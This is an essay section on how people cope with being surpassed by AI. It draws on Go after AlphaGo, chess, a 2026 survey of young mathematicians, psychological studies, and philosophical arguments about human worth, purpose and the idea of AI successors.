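### Players after AlphaGo and Deep Blue

Go and chess are the best places to see what people do after a machine surpasses them, because in both games this happened years ago and on known dates.

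AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players in history, by four games to one in March 2016. Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". In a 2024 interview with *The New York Times*, he said that losing to AI had meant, in a sense, that his entire world was collapsing, and that he could no longer enjoy the game. His account closely resembles Hofstadter's description, and Lee had actually faced the superior player. He had also fallen out with the Korean players' association, so AI may not have been his only reason for retiring.

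But Lee also said that AlphaGo had made him question human creativity and realise that he had to study Go more. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) quote this at the start of *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, which examines how other professionals responded. The study uses more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first sixty moves of each game. KataGo, a program stronger than any human, estimated how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the best move available.

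The quality of Go play had been fairly flat for 66 years, but it rose sharply after 2016. Players also left known sequences of moves earlier in the game, and their new moves got better. Before AlphaGo, new moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves on the study's quality index. Afterwards, new moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60, which nearly closed the gap.

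Shin and colleagues checked whether players had simply memorised the program's preferred moves by looking for improvement where memory could not help. About 60 per cent of human moves differed from the program's first choice, and these also improved. So did moves 21 to 50, although by move 21, 99 per cent of games no longer match any earlier game. Players also replied better when an opponent unexpectedly departed from the program's line. Some players had apparently learned how the program evaluates a position.

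The study can't show that AlphaGo caused all of this. A program also did the grading, so players who adopted a program's style would tend to score well. And the study measures how well people play, not whether they enjoy it, so Lee could have been miserable while his moves improved.

People did not give up chess when computers surpassed them. Garry Kasparov lost to Deep Blue in 1997 but remained the highest-rated player in the world until he retired in 2005. The website Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in December 2022, when a program on an ordinary phone could already beat the world champion. Many of those accounts are inactive, and free online play, the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* contributed more to the game's growth than any feeling about computers. Still, if being surpassed by machines made an activity unbearable, chess should have shrunk.

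Chess players compete against each other, so a program's strength doesn't stop anyone from becoming the best human player. Many other people lack this advantage. Deep Blue also didn't threaten most players' living, because most never earned one from chess.

### Young mathematicians in 2026

A mathematician who proves a theorem second has proved nothing new. Mathematics therefore tests what happens when machines enter the same competition as people.

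In October 2026, three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) gives the main results.

| | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | About 70% | 9% |
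| Motivation to do research | 77% | 10% |
| Prospects of a permanent post | 76% | 7% |
| Feelings about using AI in research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

Eighty-six respondents said they would be "very unhappy" if AI solved a problem they were working on, and six said they would be "very happy". Almost all answered before OpenAI released its hundreds of results in early October, and well before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

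Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) notes that taking part was voluntary and that the sample does not represent mathematicians in general. Most respondents were in the United States, and people who were upset about AI probably had more reason to answer. Respondents were also reporting intentions, and although 81 per cent had thought about changing their plans, only 8 per cent had decided to.

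Much of the distress is about jobs. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), one respondent compared the $40,000 a year it costs to employ a postdoctoral researcher with $2,000 of AI use for a professor. About 17 per cent of respondents were paying $200 a month for the best version of ChatGPT, and DeepTech suggests this was mostly because they were afraid of falling behind. Some had stopped discussing unfinished work. One group had agreed with a visitor to work on a problem without AI, and a few days later the visitor emailed them a complete AI-generated proof.

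A secure job seems to make the prospect less traumatic. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls AI "a fantastic tool" for somebody at his stage of career. He has used it to prove new theorems and proofread exams. Unlike the students, he already has a career, although AI has surpassed him in whatever sense it has surpassed them.

However, some of the fears are about purpose and understanding rather than money, and a permanent post would not remove them. More than half of the young researchers said they would leave if the only work left was digesting proofs that AI had found. Asked why they had chosen mathematics, most gave deep understanding and the creation or appreciation of beauty, with solving problems only third. One respondent explained why studying AI proofs might not satisfy people with those motives, comparing such a proof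 to a bridge between two peaks. Every plank is sound and you can walk across it, but if you have never touched the rock in the valley, you won't know why the bridge has to be there. Woodruff also reported that a young colleague felt useless.

Some of the mathematicians with the most secure careers are alarmed too. *The summer AI ate math* (Howlett, 2026) reports that Terence Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians in July that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal signed a declaration about a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*). These mathematicians object mostly to what companies are doing to a shared practice, whereas Hofstadter describes feeling inferior.

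*Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) argues that AI need not make mathematicians obsolete if the profession rewards understanding, judgement and communication rather than being first to publish. That would suit the motives most respondents gave. But changing how universities hire would take years, and someone who finishes a doctorate in 2027 can't wait that long.

### What psychologists have measured

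In his calm response to Deep Blue, Hofstadter came to see chess as mechanical but still saw the mind as mysterious. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin later found a similar response in experiments reported in *The AI Effect* (2023). They first identified human attributes that people think AI lacks, such as a sense of humour, morality and relationships, and others that people think it shares, such as using language and recognising faces. About 800 people then read an article about either advances in AI or the remarkable abilities of trees. Those who read about AI rated the first set of attributes as more essential to being human than those who read about trees did.

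Santoro and Monin see this as a response to a threat to human uniqueness. Another explanation is that an article about AI simply reminds people of what AI can't do. The experiment recorded opinions straight after a short reading, so it can't show that anybody was upset or that the effect lasts. If people do protect their self-image this way, the defence works only while machines still lack something, and Hofstadter had lost one of his main examples to EMI.

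A 2017 experiment by Jakub Złotowski, Kumar Yogeeswaran and Christoph Bartneck distinguished fear of harm from fear for our status. Participants watched a video of robots, and some learned that the robots could act on their own and ignore human orders. This group saw the robots as a greater threat to jobs and safety, and also to human identity. Autonomy raised both fears, which may be why people find them hard to tell apart.

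Being surpassed by a machine can also hurt less than being surpassed by a person. Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni (2019) asked people to imagine workers losing their jobs. Most preferred that a human rather than a robot replace someone else, but preferred a robot when the job was their own. Losing to a robot threatened their self-worth less, even though they thought it was worse for their economic future. The study mainly used imagined situations involving ordinary automation, but its findings fit what happened in chess, where people don't generally feel stupid for losing to a phone.

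Questionnaires about anxiety give more alarming numbers but weaker evidence. Alkhalifah and colleagues (2024) surveyed 300 people about AI and existential anxiety. Some fear of death was reported by 96 per cent, and anxiety about meaninglessness by about 93 per cent. Most people are somewhat afraid of death, and without a comparison group that answered similar questions about something else, we cannot tell how much of this had to do with AI.

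Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang's AI anxiety scale (2022) has 21 questions covering worry about learning to use AI, losing work to it, its misuse, and humanlike machines. They tested it on about 300 people in Taiwan. A cashier worried about losing work to AI and being unable to pay next year's rent could score high. The scale would probably miss the humbling Turing described and the collapse of beliefs Hofstadter described, because it has no questions about either.

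### Whether it is trauma in the clinical sense

Clinicians use "trauma" more narrowly than Hofstadter did. The American Psychiatric Association's manual allows a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder only after exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. Losing a belief doesn't qualify, and neither does following the news about AI. The World Health Organization's definition is broader and includes any extremely threatening or horrific event, but even that would be hard to apply to a forecast. The surveys and experiments did not diagnose anybody, so they don't support the claim that the prospect is traumatic in the clinical sense.

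Two lines of research on trauma come closer to what Hofstadter described. The psychologist Ronnie Janoff-Bulman argued in *Shattered Assumptions* (1992) that crimes, accidents and bereavements do lasting damage partly because they destroy people's belief that the world is kind, that it makes sense and that they are worth something. Hofstadter's feeling that people almost deserve to be eclipsed sounds like the loss of the third belief. But she studied people who had lived through terrible events, and losing the beliefs without such an event may not have the same effect.

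Dorthe Berntsen and David Rubin (2015) found that some Danish soldiers had intrusive images of Afghanistan before they were sent there, and that these soldiers were more likely to have symptoms of post-traumatic stress later. So people can have trauma-like symptoms about events that have not happened yet. But the soldiers expected danger to their own lives, so they are a better comparison for someone who thinks AI will kill them than for someone who feels outranked by it.

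A student who can no longer sleep or work because of AI could more plausibly have depression, an anxiety disorder or an *adjustment disorder*, which is a reaction to an identifiable source of stress that is out of proportion or stops a person from functioning. According to the American diagnostic manual, an adjustment disorder should clear up within six months after the stress and its consequences end, but AI, the source of the stress here, keeps improving.

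## Whether being surpassed is bad in itself

Harmless things can distress people, so the distress of Hofstadter and the young mathematicians does not show that being surpassed is bad. To judge whether it is, we can imagine a superintelligence that harms nobody. People keep their homes, incomes and votes, and it helps when asked and otherwise leaves us alone. Anyone who thinks we have still lost something has to say what, and the most likely answers are our rank, our purpose and our understanding of ourselves.

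### Whether human worth depended on being the cleverest

Many philosophers have held that people matter more than pigs because people can reason. If being better at reasoning makes a being matter more, a superintelligence would matter more than we do, perhaps by as much as we think we matter more than pigs.

But few people apply that rule to one another. Hospitals, for example, don't treat physicists before plumbers. In 1809 Thomas Jefferson wrote that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him "lord of the person or property of others". He was writing about the abilities of black people, and he did not live by the principle himself, since he owned more than a hundred slaves at the time.

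The philosopher John Rawls explained in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) how people of unequal ability can have equal worth. He used the example of a circle, where every point inside is equally inside, however far it is from the centre. He thought that anyone with a minimum capacity for a sense of justice has a full claim to justice, and that having more of the capacity doesn't strengthen the claim. A superintelligence with that capacity would also have a full claim, and ours would not be weakened.

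However, Rawls's threshold for equal justice excludes pigs, and a superintelligence might set a higher one that excludes us. Allen Buchanan considered a similar worry about genetically enhanced people in 2009, and doubted that there is any higher threshold for them to cross. But one could exist even if we can't describe it, just as pigs can't describe ours. It may be safer to say that a being matters because it can suffer and cares how its life goes. On that view, our worth never depended on our intelligence, so we lose none of it when something more intelligent appears. The same view makes the way we treat pigs very hard to defend.

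Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to ranking AI above humans. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she describes asking Yoshua Bengio how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. She thinks calling AI "superhuman" leads people to see themselves as slow problem-solvers and forget what they value about being human.

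Vallor is right that being superhuman at mathematics is not the same as being more than human, but her claim that the most ordinary person does vastly more than the most powerful AI was easier to defend in 2024 than it is now. Her objection also assumes that machines have no inner life, which nobody knows how to test. If somebody built a machine that had feelings and was kinder than we are, it would surpass us by Vallor's own standards, and we would then need the argument from equal worth.

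Many societies have believed that they lived beside higher minds, such as gods, angels or jinn. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas thought angels grasp at once what people have to work out step by step. He argued that angels are, on the whole, more in the image of God than humans are because their intellect is more perfect, but he did not conclude that human lives have little value.

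People can live with the belief that higher minds exist, such as angels, and some have found it comforting. But they usually believed that these minds had a place for them in some larger plan, and angels didn't compete with them at work such as proving theorems. It is probably harder to be outperformed by a superior mind every day at work than to believe that one exists.

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. In Catholic teaching, people have dignity because God made them in his image. *Antiqua et nova*, a Vatican note on AI from January 2025, concludes from this that a person's worth does not depend on skills or cognitive achievements. If that is true, no machine can reduce a person's worth by being more capable. People who don't believe in God can agree with the conclusion, but they need another argument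 for it.

### Purpose when nobody needs your help

A person could have full dignity and still have nothing worth doing. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that people build superintelligence safely, use it well, and then reach a condition he calls "post-instrumental", in which no practical purpose requires human effort.

Hammerton (2024), in a review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, explains that being surpassed could affect much more than employment. Bostrom calls the loss of jobs *shallow redundancy*, and thinks people could deal with it by learning to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation. In *deep redundancy*, much of what we do for ourselves loses its point too. Tiny robots could condition our bodies while we slept, and a machine could put knowledge straight into our brains, so nobody would have to exercise or study.

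One might reply that people always find something new to strive for. The Independent recalls a mythical land where the walls were made of sausages and the sky rained cheese. Refrigerators and delivery apps have more or less given us that kind of plenty, and we are still busy. But our efforts still achieve things that would not happen otherwise, and deep redundancy would end that.

Bostrom is optimistic anyway. He thinks intense pleasure and beauty might make up for a loss of meaning, and that machines could give us *artificial purpose* by setting us challenges that use all our abilities. Arena Magazine mentions another of his suggestions, the "gift of purpose", in which a friend wants you personally to do something for them, so a machine couldn't do it in your place.

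The philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory of meaning challenges this optimism. It holds that a meaningful life has to produce something of value in the world, which redundant people could not do. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate the good things around us. Hammerton finds the discussion effective but points out that Bostrom never says how to weigh pleasure against meaning, and doesn't systematically defend his own theory of meaning against its rivals. Bostrom therefore makes a good life in such a world seem possible, but he doesn't show that the exchange would be worth it.

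Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, welcomes the end of work because he thinks work is bad for most people most of the time, but he worries about the automation of everything else. He fears that machines could block human achievement, make the world opaque, distract us, manipulate us, and turn us into passive recipients of well-being who no longer change anything. A harmless superintelligence would not manipulate us, since manipulation is a harm, but it could still leave us passive and with little to achieve.

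Danaher considers two remedies. People could become cyborgs to keep up with the machines, but he thinks this would be risky and less attractive than it first seems. He prefers what he calls a *virtual utopia*, where people pursue goals in worlds that technology creates and sustains. In its defense, he argues that much of what we call real is already virtual. A chess title, for example, matters only because people have agreed on some rules, yet players devote their lives to winning one.

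Chess is a favourable example, though. According to Big Think, the Oxford ethicist John Tasioulas describes achievement as using human powers to meet difficult challenges for a worthwhile end. A virtual world can make a challenge as difficult as we like, but it doesn't provide the same worthwhile end, because putting out a virtual fire saves nobody.

### What a machine can take over

Whether an activity keeps its value depends on why people do it. Nautilus compares Sebastian Sawe, who ran the London Marathon in 1 hour, 59 minutes and 30 seconds, with a Bugatti that could cover the distance in about 12 minutes. The car doesn't spoil the race, because nobody runs a marathon to get somewhere. Mechanical watches also survived cheaper and far more accurate quartz watches, because some buyers care more about the watchmaker's skill than about knowing the time.

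Friendship should survive for a different reason. A friend who met somebody funnier and wiser than you would not normally want to replace you, because they are attached to you in particular. But friends also rely on each other for help, and a machine that gave better help would weaken that part of the friendship. Understanding survives because nobody else can do it for you. You would still have to learn general relativity to understand it, however well a machine understood it.

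Rescue is different because when a machine takes over the work, the rescuer loses something real, but the people who needed rescuing gain much more. Suppose a lifeguard pulls a swimmer out of the sea, and a machine would have done it two seconds later. The lifeguard was brave and skilful but made almost no difference. It would be monstrous to switch the machine off so that lifeguards could matter again. Medical research is similar, since a scientist who wanted patients to wait ten years for a human to find the cure would have the wrong priorities.

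Few people are waiting for answers in pure mathematics, so a machine that finds one thirty years early does little good to offset what mathematicians lose. This may be one reason their distress is so visible.

*Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) presents an economic model in which inventing a machine that could do a task can make the task less meaningful to people who still have the job, even if the machine doesn't do their work. The inventor does not pay for that loss at firms that don't adopt the machine, so an invention can be profitable and still leave people worse off.

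Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, thinks the usual advice to find meaning somewhere else overlooks how closely the things that give a life meaning are tied to the rest of it. Someone who has organised their friendships, habits and choice of home town around a vocation can't simply replace it with a hobby. This point is strongest for people in the middle of their lives when the change comes, because those who grow up afterwards could build their lives around something else from the start.

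### A mathematician whose problem is gone

Suppose a mathematician has worked on a conjecture for six years and a machine proves it overnight. The table lists what she might have wanted from the problem.

| What she wanted | After the machine's proof |
|---|---|
| To know whether the conjecture is true | She knows, years early |
| To understand why it is true | She still can, perhaps with the machine's help |
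| To enjoy working on it | She has had six years, but may not want to go on |
| To be the first to prove it | Gone |
| To do something other people needed | Gone for the proof, uncertain for the explanation |

Scott Aaronson is in roughly her position. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes him as saying he doesn't expect ever again to "prove a theorem because I'm actually needed to prove it". He doesn't say he will stop proving theorems. He expects to lose the last row of the table, but he can keep the second and perhaps the third.

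Some mathematicians think the first proof of a theorem was never the most valuable part of mathematics. Goldreich, in *On the current debate about AI replacing Mathematicians*, argues that the right question is what humans can understand, not what machines can prove. History gives this view some support. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that Niels Abel's original proof that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree is now nearly forgotten, while the concepts Évariste Galois introduced soon afterwards transformed algebra.

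David Bessis became well known for solving a classical problem in his field, but in *The fall of the theorem economy* he says he is prouder of the definitions that made the solution possible. He calls the David who solved the problem "a social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions. By that standard, he should feel vindicated now that machines are making theorems easy to produce, but he was more troubled than he had ever expected to be. Either his theory of what matters in mathematics leaves out something he valued, or his feelings have not yet adjusted to it.

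Explaining the machines' results seems like the natural work for human mathematicians to turn to, but McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, describes how much of it AI already does. For example, Claude drafted a readable 73-page account of the Riemann proof under Jimmie Adriazola's direction. McBurnett also quotes Tao, who agrees with Etingof and Gerovitch that being first matters too much and wants more effort to go into finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof". Tao called AI's record at explanatory writing "decidedly mixed", since it tends to dwell on trivial points and hurry past the interesting ones, but it will presumably improve. Definitions may not remain human work either. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that AI would produce insightful definitions as well as proofs within a few years.

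So she can still understand mathematics, but other people may no longer need her to provide that understanding. The mathematician Jean-Pierre Serre, speaking on his 100th birthday in September, preferred to talk about "the pleasure one finds in watching mathematics move forward". This is very close to Bostrom's answer to Metz, and a machine can't take that pleasure away. But it comes more easily to someone with Serre's achievements than to a student who hasn't proved anything yet.

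Most people have never made a discovery, and their lives are not empty. They do have somebody who relies on them, such as a child, a patient or a colleague. If machines took that away too, many more people would lose what the mathematician has lost, and they would have less reason to be consoled by the beauty of the results.

### Whether we would think less of the human mind

Hofstadter's fear about Chopin concerns what a machine's success would reveal about people. Chandra Sripada, quoted by Neuroskeptic, asks more generally whether we could still regard the mind with awe after someone had shown how it works.

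Neuroskeptic answers that it depends on the mechanism. A *deflationary* explanation shows that something is simpler than it looked. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, seemed to hold a conversation but mostly repeated the user's words with small changes. Researchers who look inside modern AI models find about as much complexity as the models' behaviour suggests, so explaining them doesn't make them less impressive. The same is probably true of brains. Mathematicians felt awe at the Riemann proof even though they knew a computer program had helped produce it.

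Hofstadter's own example is harder to answer this way, because EMI was a much simpler program than a modern language model. It took existing scores apart and recombined the pieces. But it could imitate Chopin only because he had already written the music. Imitating a style may be easy even if inventing one is not, so EMI diminished Chopin's achievement less than Hofstadter feared.

A machine that invented a style as good as Chopin's by some equally simple method would be more troubling. Even then, Hofstadter would have lost a belief that was already false when he first loved the mazurkas. Such a loss can be very painful, as people who have lost their religion often report. Still, it is odd to say that the machine took something from him, unless people are better off deceived.

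The opacity on Danaher's list is a more serious loss. He expects a new era of "techno-superstition", in which people depend on systems they can't understand. Most of us already depend on vaccines and phones that we couldn't explain, but some people can, and anyone with enough time and talent can become one of them. That might no longer be true if we come to depend on discoveries like the seventeen-million-line proof.

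### Welcoming our successors

In *Mind Children*, Moravec compared the machines to grown children, who go off to seek their own fortunes while their aged parents fade away. He thought very little would be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us.

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, now defends a similar view. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he gives four reasons why AI or technologically enhanced humans will inevitably succeed us:

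1. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should go.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

At most, this shows that succession will happen. Sutton accepts that it could go badly, so he needs other reasons to welcome it. He sees succession as one of the great transitions in the history of the universe, from dust to stars, then to life, and now to minds designed by other minds. He says people can reproduce without understanding how intelligence works, whereas the designers of AI will understand it and so can change it. *The future of AI* recommends "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Sutton thinks we can choose whether to see the machines as our offspring or as strangers who should horrify us.

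The contrast with reproduction does not fit today's AI very well because, as Pachocki wrote, developers grow these systems more than they design them. The comparison with children also leaves out the eight billion people alive now, who did not choose to create AI successors. Parents usually chose to have children, and they can accept being replaced by them because they were going to die anyway. Sutton himself says that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people, which is hard to reconcile with calling it inevitable. He adds that most people have never had much influence over nation states or nuclear weapons. That is true, but it is a better argument for giving people more influence than for taking away what they have.

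Patel's main reply is that kinship isn't enough and that what matters is the successors' values. If we learned that the next generation of humans would be Nazis, we would not want to hand them power just because they were human. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel doubted it, but pointed out that parents don't settle what true morality is before teaching their children to be honest and to refuse to do harm.

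It also matters whether the successors experience anything. In his 2014 book on superintelligence, Bostrom imagined a civilisation full of technical marvels in which nobody was conscious, and called it a Disneyland without children. If Vallor is right that an AI tool is "dark inside", leaving the world to such systems would mean leaving it to nobody. If she is wrong, keeping conscious minds as servants forever could be a great injustice. That would strongly support Sutton's warning, reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, against keeping AI agents in an inferior position. Since nobody can yet tell which is true, and people might be unable to reverse a handover, there is good reason not to hurry.

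These objections are much weaker if people become the successors. Arena Magazine criticises *Deep Utopia* for imagining humans who rule a "solved" universe while keeping the biology and desires that evolved on the African savanna, and expects anyone who lives to see such a world to change. If people enhanced themselves slowly and by choice, nobody would have to be replaced, and at least some of the successors would clearly have experiences. Anyone who refused enhancement would still live beside far more capable minds.

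### How much evidence the horror provides

A strong feeling that something is wrong can be evidence that it is, even if nobody can explain why. The physician and ethicist Leon Kass argued in 1997 that people's repugnance at human cloning expresses a wisdom they can't fully put into words. The New Atlantis' *Offloading Ourselves* (2026), the founding document of an AI ethics council partly inspired by one Kass led, uses such feelings more modestly. It starts from the "jarring" experience of meeting a technology that surpasses us in some ways, and asks what that experience should teach us about ourselves.

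Repugnance is sometimes a sound moral guide, as with cannibalism, but it has also led people to wrongly condemn interracial marriage. Many people, including Kass, had serious moral objections to fertilising human eggs in a laboratory. More than ten million children have since been born that way, and most people now find it unremarkable.

The more likely people would be to feel horror at being surpassed even if nothing were wrong with it, the weaker their horror is as evidence that it is bad. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they would feel it if being surpassed were a real loss, and a 75 per cent chance if being surpassed only threatened their status or was unfamiliar. Someone who began with even odds that the loss was real should then move to about 55 per cent. These numbers are invented, but Turing and others had good reasons to expect wounded pride in either case, so the true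 shift is probably small. People also find it hard to imagine a superintelligence that is certain to be harmless, so some of what they feel about the harmless case is likely to be fear of the dangerous one.

Bostrom and Ord proposed the *reversal test* (2006) to detect a mere preference for how things are now. They ask anyone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity whether it would be good to reduce it. Someone who is horrified by minds far above ours should say whether we would be better off if the cleverest people were less clever. Almost nobody thinks we would, but it would be a strange coincidence if the present gap between ordinary people and the most intelligent minds were exactly the right size.

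A fair reply is that ordinary people can still learn from the cleverest humans and contribute alongside them, but could not if the gap were large enough. But then the complaint is about purpose and understanding rather than rank, and a small increase in the gap would do no harm.

Joe Carlsmith's essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024) addresses the part of the horror that comes from the minds being unfamiliar. It begins with Timothy Treadwell, who loved grizzly bears and spent thirteen summers living among them in Alaska before one killed him in 2003. Carlsmith finds something admirable, but also something badly mistaken, in Treadwell's gentleness towards creatures so unlike him. He wants people to be able to meet an artificial mind with curiosity and respect without assuming that it will respond in kind.

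The essays also respond to the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks fear of AI is largely the human habit of distrusting outsiders. Carlsmith accepts that this is a real danger, but argues that much of the worry about what an AI would do with unlimited power applies to a human with unlimited power too, so it can't be only a prejudice against strangers. We can test our own reactions by imagining a human in the AI's place. If we would feel the same about a human dictator, our objection is to the concentration of power. But a feeling that disappears when we imagine the same abilities in a person we like was probably about strangeness, and deserves less weight.

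Waiting to see whether the horror fades, as it did with test-tube babies, may not settle the question, because people also get used to real losses. A child born in 2060 may not miss making discoveries, just as someone who has spent their whole life in a comfortable prison may not miss walking in the hills. John Stuart Mill thought the best judges between two ways of living are people who have tried both. The closest we have to such judges are the Go professionals who played both before and after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, and they disagree. Lee could no longer enjoy the game, while many of his rivals kept playing and improved.
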